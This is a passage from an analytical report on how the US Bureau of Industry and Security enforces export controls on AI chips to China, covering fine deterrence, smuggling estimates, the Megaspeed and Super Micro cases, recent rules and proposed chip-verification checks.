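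According to Peters, the maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. A smuggler who sells $1 million worth of AI servers at a profit of $500,000 would therefore face a fine of up to $2 million. At that maximum, the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of being fined is above 25%. More generally, the chance of a fine has to exceed half the profit margin (profit divided by the value of the sale).

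This assumes that BIS always imposes and collects the maximum, and that the smuggler cares only about the average outcome. It also leaves out prison and forfeiture. Changing the assumptions moves the threshold a lot:

| Assumption changed | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|
| None (50% profit, maximum fine) | 25% |
| Profit is 10% | 5% |
| Profit is 100% | 50% |
| Fines average half the maximum | 50% |
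| The government also takes the profit from anyone it fines | 20% |
| The fine comes four years later, and the smuggler discounts the future by 10% a year | 37% |
| Congress raises the maximum to four times the transaction | 12.5% |

More investigators would raise the chance of a fine and shorten the wait for it. Congress could in theory get a similar effect by raising the maximum fine. Peters asked it to consider doing so, and pending bills might do it, according to CSIS. Peters compared the current limit with the law on arms exports, which he said allows up to about $1.2 million per transaction. Copying that flat amount would have little effect on AI server sales, because the current limit already allows fines of twice a sale's value, which is more than $1.2 million for any sale above $600,000. A higher multiple would have more effect, but only on companies that BIS can find and that have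 the money to pay.

The risk of prison probably matters more to individual smugglers than fines do. The 2018 act allows sentences of up to 20 years, and someone who would risk a fine for a 50% profit might not risk prison. Companies can't go to prison, so the fine calculation fits them better, though they also have to consider the harm to their reputation.

Which chips the controls ban also affects deterrence, because smugglers can charge more for a chip that has no legal supply. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network smuggling H200s into China. Hours later, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the same chip there, which senators complained about in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Legal sales should lower the price smugglers can charge for an H200, so the same risk of punishment would deter more of them. But legal sales also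 give China the chips that the control was meant to keep from it. No approved buyer had received an H200 by mid-May 2026, so smugglers had little legal competition until then.

### How many chips smugglers move

In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and the public evidence they used instead, such as press reports about individual deals, is incomplete.

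The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It based this figure on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the trade. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 33,000 chips, or a little over 130,000 a year. This is close to the think tank's median, but the agreement gives less support to either estimate than it seems to, because both depend on the deals that reporters and researchers happened to find.

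Comparing the estimates with the fines shows roughly how far enforcement is from the 25% threshold. The last column below shows the share of the maximum possible fines that BIS would have collected if all $192 million in fiscal 2025 penalties had been for AI chip smuggling.

| Chips smuggled in a year | Value at $30,000 each | Maximum fines | Share covered by $192 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | 32% |
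| 140,000 | $4.2 billion | $8.4 billion | 2% |
| 300,000 | $9 billion | $18 billion | 1% |

Fines alone might be enough to deter a smuggler with a 50% profit at the lowest estimate, but they are far too small at the median. The true share is lower in every row, since about half of the $192 million matches the penalty on Cadence, which sold software. The figures also come from slightly different years.

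If the chance of a fine rose in proportion to enforcement positions, the requested increase from 299 to 669 would multiply it by about 2.2. The chance would have to be about 11% today to reach 25%. At the median estimate, even a much larger Export Enforcement would have to rely on prison sentences, tips from companies, or chips that are harder to divert.

Trade statistics sometimes reveal diversion. According to Fortune (2024), a Senate subcommittee found that exports from four American chipmakers to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, as Russia was looking for ways around the controls. Neither country had an obvious need for so many more chips. Shipments of AI servers to Malaysia are harder to interpret, because Malaysia is building large data centers that could use them.

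The same article, published in December 2024, describes "vast, barely disguised smuggling networks" serving China. BIS had close to its full staff at the time, so the 2025 departures can't have created these networks.

The largest known diversion may have happened through orders to a chip manufacturer rather than smuggling of finished chips. Huawei used a front company to order chips from TSMC, potentially millions of them, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). An estimate based on black-market sales of Nvidia chips would miss these orders.

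### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with diverting servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia. The case involves Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Kessler described it as a "multi-billion dollar scheme" and said BIS agents had helped obtain the indictment. If the allegations are roughly right, this one scheme was large compared with the think tank's median estimate for a whole year.

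Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tons and doesn't fit in a backpack. Senators quoted the remark in a March 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. A server's weight does little to prevent the kind of diversion described in the indictment, in which the goods travel as ordinary freight with a plausible buyer and false paperwork. To detect it, investigators need someone on site to check whether the servers arrived and stayed.

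The indictment is mixed evidence about BIS's capacity. The bureau helped build one of the largest chip cases so far despite having too few staff, but the sale of billions of dollars' worth of servers suggests that the scheme ran for some time before anyone stopped it.

In response, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Commerce to pause and review every active license for advanced Nvidia chips and servers going to China and Southeast Asian countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026). They argued that BIS could no longer rely on assurances from executives with a financial interest in the sale. The pause and review would have made the licensing backlog worse, and replacing those assurances with BIS's own checks would take a lot of staff time.

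### What happened to the Megaspeed investigation

The controversy over the investigation of Megaspeed's past purchases is separate from the dispute over whether to restrict its future ones by putting it on the Entity List. Trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) show that Megaspeed spent at least $4.8 billion on Nvidia-based equipment from June 2024 to February 2026. It is not publicly known how much of the equipment, if any, reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

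The Commerce and Justice departments say they began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing "suspicious activity". Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that the departments asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and later inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. US officials had also found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center, according to an October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office. In the letter, Cotton asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed, which the department had already been investigating for about a year.

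BIS therefore had people working on Megaspeed who had gathered evidence. The allegations are about what their superiors did in the second half of 2025.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators that he called Kessler about Nvidia's "strange issue" with Megaspeed, and that Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials on the case. When Teter asked them about it, they replied that sharing information about an ongoing investigation would be "highly unusual." This account comes from *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority.

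The New York Times reported that the agents were alarmed because Teter's email in August 2025 said Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Some officials thought this broke procedure and might taint the case, and the Justice Department took over the case to protect it, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). The Times says the handover was quick but that work stopped "late last year", which could be several months after the email. The handover may therefore have had other reasons, since a serious criminal case has to go to the Justice Department eventually.

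Commerce's version is more favorable to Kessler. An unnamed Commerce official said the agents forwarded Teter's emails, and that within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists this as an allegation, along with the claim that Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. The two versions are compatible, since Kessler could have carelessly put a lawyer in touch with investigators and then tried to limit the damage.

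According to YAC News, someone told the investigators after Teter's call to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, and there was a separate order not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department. Commerce has not said who gave the first instruction or whether either one slowed the case. Clearing all contact through Kessler could prevent leaks and improper approaches, but it would also let a political appointee decide which questions the agents could ask their most important witness.

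Accounts of when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed also conflict. The government says Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, while Teter testified that he ordered the block that October. The trade records show purchases until February 2026. Teter said Nvidia may not have told manufacturers that build servers with its chips about a block on related companies, so equipment could have kept arriving through those manufacturers. Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). An agency that relies on a company's own records to trace chips needs agents with the time and permission to resolve such contradictions.

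Singapore was also investigating Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about servers. According to Public Trust Tracker, it asked the US government for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". This could be because of the handover, the empty posts abroad, or a decision not to cooperate.

### Dozens of other cases

Former officials say Megaspeed was not an exception. On December 3, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* added detail to the November allegations of inaction at Commerce. Dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce." Investigators grew so frustrated with interference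 from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). A BIS spokesman had said in November that enforcement was at an all-time high.

If the spokesman meant fines, both sides could be right, because BIS could have been tough on software and equipment makers while investigations involving Nvidia's chips stalled. When Peters and Kessler described large penalties, they named Cadence, Applied Materials, Bosch and Exyte, none of which was penalized for selling AI chips. The AI chip cases they mentioned were criminal prosecutions in Texas and Florida and the Super Micro indictment, all of which involve the Justice Department.

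That pattern doesn't prove interference. Prosecutors usually handle smuggling through front companies, and American manufacturers that break the rules usually settle. The former officials may also have grievances, and the cases that one agent said "ground virtually to a halt" may have been waiting for evidence from abroad. But agents who were only short of time would probably have set the weaker cases aside. Taking cases to the FBI, which has its own agents and reports to a different cabinet officer, makes more sense if they thought their own department was the obstacle.

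A case that moves to the FBI can end in a conviction without adding to BIS's administrative penalties, so a low number of BIS actions on AI chips could understate successful enforcement.

### The inquiries in Congress

Congress became much more interested in November 2026, when Huang admitted to an affair. Reports said it was with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials believe spied for China (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). Singapore says its own investigation is unrelated to espionage. The affair drew most of the attention, but several of the inquiries are about how Commerce enforced the law.

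The Republican chairs of the House committees on China, foreign affairs and intelligence arranged the interviews with Huang and Teter. The foreign affairs chair also asked Kessler to appear at a hearing. The Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee asked Lutnick to testify on December 10, and CBS News now gives the date as December 17. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that House Democrats wrote to Lutnick on November 19 about Nvidia's influence on that investigation. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that the top Democrats on the two congressional tax committees opened another inquiry into the administration's dealings with the company. Criticism from both parties makes it harder to dismiss the concerns as partisan.

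In his interview, Teter said that in early 2026 Kessler sent him draft national security conditions for selling H200s to China. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, to help Kessler, Teter showed the draft to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with several US agencies at Kessler's request. Regulators often ask companies whether a condition is workable. But with fewer policy staff and less contact with its advisory committees, BIS may have found it easier to rely on the seller's lawyer, or Kessler may have preferred to.

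Warren had been asking for records since the summer. On July 23 she invoked a clause of the 2018 act that requires Commerce to give the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committee, on request, information it obtains under the export regulations. Most powers to demand documents belong to the majority, so this clause gives the minority unusual access to licensing and enforcement information.

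Warren's demand concerned the rule BIS wrote in January 2025 in response to the Huawei case. The rule requires chip manufacturers such as TSMC to assume that an advanced chip needs an export license unless they have checked the customer. Warren argues that this rule depended on the worldwide license requirement in the AI diffusion rule, which BIS accidentally removed when it stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. If she is right, a front company could have ordered chips without anyone breaking the law, and hiring more investigators would not have helped.

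In her second letter, dated July 29, she asks how many employees have left BIS since January 2025 and how many it has replaced. She also asks whether BIS has stopped sending people to international export-control meetings and, if so, whether the cause is "reduced staffing or a policy determination" (Senate Banking Committee).

### Too few investigators or leaders who did not act

The pause in Entity List additions looks more like a deliberate policy than the result of too few staff. BIS added 465 entries in 2023 but, according to Warren's July letter, had added none since October 9, 2025. The letter cites a Reuters report that officials had flagged more than 100 companies as security risks and that the administration held off on listing them. Because officials had already identified these companies, the delay seems to have come from higher up rather than from a lack of researchers. The timing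 also suggests a deliberate policy, since the pause closely followed the affiliates rule and the trade talks with China.

In both the Megaspeed case and the CBS interviews, agents reportedly had evidence but were prevented from using it. Hiring more agents would not have fixed that, and might have produced more stalled cases. However, this account rests mostly on unnamed sources, and the department denies it.

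A shortage of investigators explains the smuggling that BIS never finds better than a desire by its leaders to protect Nvidia does. Agents who each carry more than 20 cases have little time to follow up weak leads, and estimates of smuggling suggest that most smuggled shipments go unpunished. The same was true before 2025, when the bureau had different leaders who were not accused of protecting Nvidia.

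The two problems can also worsen each other. An investigator who must hand a case to the FBI may spend weeks explaining it to people who know less about export rules. Experienced agents who see cases stall may leave, as Gailmard and Patty's theory would predict, and their replacements will find fewer smugglers even under leaders who want to catch them.

The administration's budget requests are evidence against the idea that Trump shrank export enforcement because he opposed it. But leaders may have wanted strict enforcement in general, just not against buyers of Nvidia's chips while Trump was negotiating with China. BIS's case files could help test this, because they would show when agents last worked on each case, who told them to stop, and whether chip cases stalled more often than cases about other goods. Control of Congress changes hands in January 2027, and the new majorities will be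 able to subpoena the files.

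## What the text of the rules shows about limited capacity

The public can't see BIS's case files but can read its rules, each of which assigns work to someone. When BIS requires its officials to judge each sale, it assumes that it has the staff to do so. When it requires a data center to investigate its own customers, it may be assuming that it lacks the staff, or that the data center would do the job better. The text rarely gives the reason, and an agency is unlikely to state in a regulation that it is short of staff.

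### Thresholds and case-by-case review

With a fixed performance threshold, most of the work comes before the first sale. Engineers have to choose a measure that reflects what a chip can do for AI and set a limit, then repeat both steps when a manufacturer designs a chip to fit just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the A800. After that, anyone with a data sheet can tell whether a chip needs a license. If BIS refuses almost every application for chips above the limit, it needs few officers to run the system.

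A rule requiring case-by-case review is easier to write than a threshold and harder to design around, but an officer has to judge the chip, the buyer and the likely use for every application. Which method takes less staff time depends on the number of applications. If revising a threshold takes ten people half a year, or about 9,000 hours, and a careful review takes 40 hours (both numbers are invented), case-by-case review takes less time only below about 225 applications a year.

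*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for H200-class chips. Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, report that by May 11 BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties across only 21 applications, or about 42,000 chips each. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. A few good officers could handle 21 applications, but a mistake in one could send tens of thousands of chips to the wrong users.

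The rule also leaves much of the checking to others. The buyer has to screen its remote users, according to the Federal Register text. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and law firm Pillsbury notes that it may test a sample of its own choosing. The Federal Register text also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers. If all the approved chips went to China, Nvidia and AMD would need to have shipped about 1.76 million of the same products to American customers, and BIS would have to rely largely on the companies' own sales records to check this.

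### The AI diffusion rule

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited the number of decisions by sorting countries into groups. It barred sales to adversaries such as China, capped exports to about 120 countries and exempted 18 allies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. A national cap makes each sale easier to judge while the country is well below it, but someone must track each country's total and decide who gets the last of the allowance. The rule also set security requirements for storing chips and controlled some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so BIS would have needed people who understood computer security.

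The officials who wrote the rule knew they would not have to administer it, because they published it in the last week of Biden's term and gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it and a year for some provisions (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025). Export Administration had gained one position in 11 years, and Congress had held the bureau's budget flat. The rule is therefore weak evidence that anyone thought BIS could administer a worldwide system, and may only show what the outgoing officials wanted their successors to do.

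In May 2025 BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). By spring 2026 Commerce had withdrawn its latest attempt at a replacement, Transport Topics reports. The formal rescission took until November.

Lost expertise could explain part of the delay, because rescinding the diffusion rule required the kind of specialists BIS had been losing. The rule had rearranged older controls, so BIS couldn't delete it without removing provisions the administration wanted. The rescission kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for chip manufacturing, and it restored earlier license requirements for several groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster explains.

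But the administration also had little reason to hurry, because its promise not to enforce the rule had immediately satisfied the companies and allied governments that had protested against it. The withdrawn replacement suggests that someone could write a draft but that the leadership couldn't agree on one, or changed its mind. Indecision probably explains the lack of a replacement better than limited capacity does. It explains the failure to take the old rule off the books less well, because an administration that had firmly rejected the rule gained little by keeping it.

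### The affiliates rule

The Entity List works by name, so a listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name and buy through it until officials list that one too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* removed some of the need to list subsidiaries one by one. It automatically extends the restrictions to any company that is at least half owned by listed parties, counting their shares together. For example, a distributor is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 25%.

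This rule seems well suited to an agency with too few researchers, because BIS doesn't have to find each subsidiary and put it to a vote. Exporters do the research instead. If an exporter can't determine exactly who owns a buyer, the strictest license requirement applies, according to law firm Thompson Coburn (2025). BIS would still have needed staff to answer ownership questions and handle applications from exporters who couldn't determine who owned a buyer. The rule took effect immediately, with some exceptions for up to 60 days (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

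The affiliates rule's docket number suggests that BIS did not rush the rule. BIS docket numbers seem to begin with a date. The January 2026 chip rule's number starts with 260112, three days before publication, and the November 2026 rule's number starts with 261116, the day BIS filed it. The affiliates rule's number starts with 250509, but BIS didn't publish the rule until the end of September. If the pattern holds, some version existed by May 9, 2025, and BIS had more than four months to hear objections, including career staff's disputed warning that the rule would be hard to implement.

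The suspension was part of the trade truce with China, so diplomacy explains it much better than a lack of staff does. BIS did not run the rule long enough to show whether the reported warning was right. The suspension returned BIS to listing companies one by one, at a time when it had paused additions to the list.

### The guidance on Chinese subsidiaries

Since November 2023, companies have needed a license to sell advanced chips to any buyer whose ultimate parent is based in China, wherever the buyer is. The diffusion rule moved that requirement from one section of the regulations to another. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, compliance staff at distributors began asking whether the older requirement still applied, according to Tech Times.

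On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS posted guidance confirming that the requirement applied. BIS says it had enforced the requirement all along, but some administration officials reportedly disagreed in private.

Tech Times says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but the announcement that supposedly opened it came only about a year before the guidance. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* also reports a gap of one year. If the gap began in May 2025, it followed the first departures and dismissals of that year, so a loss of expertise could have contributed to it.

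If the gap was an error, an experienced drafter might have prevented it with one sentence saying which older controls remained in force. BIS still had some experienced drafters in May 2025, but its leaders may not have asked them, as reportedly happened with the chip-design software that month. Nvidia and its customers stood to gain from the ambiguity, and the president wanted to sell more chips, but there is no public evidence that anyone left the gap open deliberately. A shortage of people to write the guidance can't explain a year's delay, because BIS wrote it within two days of the memo.

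Licensing records for those 12 months would help settle whether there was a gap in practice. The officials who deny the gap are mostly right if sellers kept applying to supply Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore and BIS kept deciding the applications, but they are wrong if the applications stopped while the sales continued. The guidance did not make data centers stop using chips that had already arrived, so any damage from the gap would have lasted.

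### The November 2026 rule

BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export, according to law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that no one could ship to it without a license. The legal interpretation that created this gap long predates the recent staff losses at BIS.

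The November rule works around the old interpretation by regulating the chips instead of the rental. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder for an operator to stay under the limit by splitting customers among several buildings. A data center that takes on Chinese customers later may also need a license.

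The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the seller reports the sales. The five-country requirement looks a bit like the blunt control that Farrell and Newman's theory implies a government short of investigators would use. But BIS can approve individual buyers, and the rule is written to target Chinese users wherever the data center is.

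Data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The shortage of staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not necessarily explain this requirement. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had already required foundries to check chip designers. BIS issued that rule before the 2025 staff departures and described it as a response to public requests for more guidance. Companies also know things about their customers that BIS would struggle to find out, however many staff it had.

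BIS still has work to do when private companies run checks, and the new rule adds to that work in some ways. Under the January 2025 rule, a chip designer or packaging company has to apply to BIS to get on the approved list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained this requirement in April, when it gave companies more time because it was behind on applications. The November rule narrows the other ways some designers can satisfy a foundry, so more of them may need BIS approval. BIS must also read the reports on exempt sales and watch for countries that tolerate evasion, although its International Policy Office had no staff by the spring.

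The deadline for existing data centers is even harder to reconcile with BIS's record. Those already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, by February 17, 2027. The legal limit for deciding an application is also 90 days, and more than half of the companies in CSIS's survey reported average waits of over 180 days. A data center that applied on the first day could easily miss the deadline. The drafters either didn't check how long licensing takes or were willing to let the delay work as a ban.

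BIS's press office says that Treasury and the NSC wrote the rule, which might explain why the deadline doesn't allow for BIS's backlog. But the text BIS published lists the director of its AI and computing division as the contact for technical questions, so BIS's engineers will have to explain the rule.

Treasury's leadership may not have known the chip policy very well. In *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, Catalini and Rugaber (2026) quote the Treasury secretary as saying that Trump had been clear that China "should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s". But Trump had agreed 11 months earlier to sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the H100. The statement could have been a slip, and a cabinet secretary doesn't draft technical rules, but it reflects poorly on the department that supposedly took over the drafting.

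The rule is long and complicated. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts it at 132 pages. Timura and Toussaint had expected a depleted BIS to write simpler rules, so the government either still had people who could draft complicated ones or found them outside the bureau. Huang resigned from Nvidia on a Thursday and BIS released the rule that Sunday. Nobody could draft 132 pages of regulation in three days, so much of the text must have existed already, and the scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content.

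The House had also passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, so pressure for a rule like this did not depend on who worked at BIS. ABC News reports that Trump was leaving for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, which would have been a diplomatic reason to wait, but the administration went ahead. Diplomacy may still have softened the terms. BIS will review applications case by case instead of presuming denial, and the license requirement for data centers doesn't cover the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. The exemption for American-owned buyers spares BIS a lot of applications and gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. Either a staff shortage or effective lobbying could have produced that exemption, and the text doesn't show which.

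### Checks that need fewer officials

If BIS can't hire enough people, companies and technology might do some of the work. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ten checks they think BIS could have working within about a year. They conclude that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully close the bureau's resource gap. The effectiveness ratings below are theirs.

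| Check | Effectiveness | People it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Low | Reviewers who can spot forgeries |
| On-site inspections | High | Inspectors who can travel and test hardware |
| Fixed cameras in data centers | Medium | Auditors to run sessions and look for faked video |
| Live video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Auditors who know what to ask to see |
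| Random requests to send back a chip | High | Registry staff, and trained staff at US embassies or trade offices |
| Locating chips by response time | High | Engineers at chip companies, and investigators to follow up |
| Stricter customer checks before a sale | Medium | Compliance staff at exporters |
| Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Auditors, and officials to accredit them |
| Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Low | Compliance staff at exporters |
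| Audits of computing power sold by cloud companies | Medium | Auditors with access to cloud records |

The ratings are judgments, not the results of trials, and even the best-rated checks can fail. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only read the labels would have missed the substitution.

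To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Smugglers can't get around the limit on how fast signals travel, which is about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds is therefore at most about 500 kilometers away and can't be in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because the chip may be far away or the connection may be poor. Someone who controlled the trusted server could also fake the timing. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which they consider low compared with the profit margins of the major chip manufacturers.

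The method works only when a chip is running and connected. It would not have located the controlled chips that US officials reportedly found still in their boxes in Malaysia, though a chip that does not respond for months might warrant an inspection. Researchers have tested a rudimentary version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of location check on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

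Random return requests are less technical. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office, where staff would check that they were genuine. If an owner has diverted a tenth of its chips, 30 random requests have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it has diverted 1%, BIS would need about 300 requests for a similar chance. The number hardly depends on how many chips the owner has, so the checks remain manageable even for very large data centers. The burden on honest owners is also small, since operators already replace chips that fail. In one study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, they replaced about nine in every 2,000 a year.

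The three checks rated high all establish where a chip is, while checks on who is using it, or for what, rate medium at most. The November rule is mostly about remote users, and a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass every location check. Stricter customer checks can reveal a hidden owner before a sale, but they can't show whom a data center serves a year later. Audits of cloud companies could, but Avellar and Grunewald class them as novel, so BIS would be starting with little experience in the area where it most needs help enforcing its newest rule.

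### Outside auditors and better data

BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could do most of these checks. Auditors are attractive because companies could pay for them and BIS would not have to hire them, but no accreditation system exists yet. BIS would need rule writers to set one up, technical staff to decide who qualifies, and inspectors to repeat some of the audits. An auditor who depends on a data center for next year's contract also has an incentive to be lenient. The January 2026 rule addresses a similar problem by setting conflict-of-interest requirements for testing laboratories and barring any that a Chinese company controls. But those laboratories test chips in the United States, which is much easier than finding out who owns a customer in Johor.

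Auditors also tend to look where they are told to. Avellar and Grunewald point out that international nuclear inspectors once relied heavily on visits to individual facilities, which contributed to their failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. Finding an undeclared data center takes intelligence analysts and tips, so BIS couldn't rely on auditors alone.

Better data would help both auditors and officials. An inspector who doesn't know which chips should be in a building can't easily tell what is missing. BIS's records show how many chips companies have shipped over time but not how many are at a site now, and ordinary recordkeeping rules don't require an inventory. BIS already requires inventories and twice-yearly reports from the data centers in its pre-approval program, and could extend both requirements to other buyers. Avellar and Grunewald also propose a central registry of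 chips and an online system in which AI would review much of the paperwork.

The registry would save time on routine checks, but BIS would have to write its rules, follow up with companies that don't report, and employ people who can build and maintain the system. BIS had already failed to get money from Congress to start modernizing its computers. Someone would also have to act on the results. In the Megaspeed case, investigators reportedly already had evidence but lacked permission to use it, and a registry would not have changed that.

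### Do the controls leak however many people enforce them?

Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie raised a more basic objection in *Whack-a-Chip*, a 2024 paper on the "futility" of hardware controls. They argued that Chinese AI companies were using restricted chips anyway and getting more out of weaker ones. Their main example was Tencent, which powered a large AI model with H20s, chips that Nvidia could then sell to China without a license. If they are right, a bigger and more expert BIS would be enforcing a policy that can't work.

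Tencent's H20s are evidence that the threshold was generous, but they are little evidence of how well it was enforced. Much of what has come out since also reflects the rules more than their enforcement. Chinese companies rented chips abroad because BIS had decided in 2009 that they could. BIS approved 150,000 H200-class chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries. Some companies may have bought Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries because officials had left the rule unclear. Better drafting or a different policy could have stopped each of these, so they don't show that controls leak no matter how well the government designs and staffs them.

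The license applications also suggest that smuggling had fallen far short of demand. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips, about 24 times the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. Sellers may have asked for more than they expected to sell, the applications may cover several years of orders, and the two figures cover different mixes of chips. Beijing's objections had also kept the approved chips from arriving by mid-May. Still, requests on this scale would be hard to explain if Chinese companies could easily have bought what they needed on the black market.

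The argument about efficiency is harder to answer. Better software makes a fixed number of chips, smuggled or legal, more useful each year. American companies can use the same improvements on far more chips, which helps preserve a lead but doesn't help if the aim is to keep China from ever building a model with a particular dangerous ability. More staff at BIS could make chips scarcer in China but could not stop programmers there from using them more efficiently.

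Gupta, Walker and Reddie are surely right that some chips will get through whatever BIS does. Nobody knows how many fewer would get through with another hundred investigators, because nobody can count the missing chips. Random return requests would give the first direct estimate of how many are missing, based on the share of chips that owners failed to produce.
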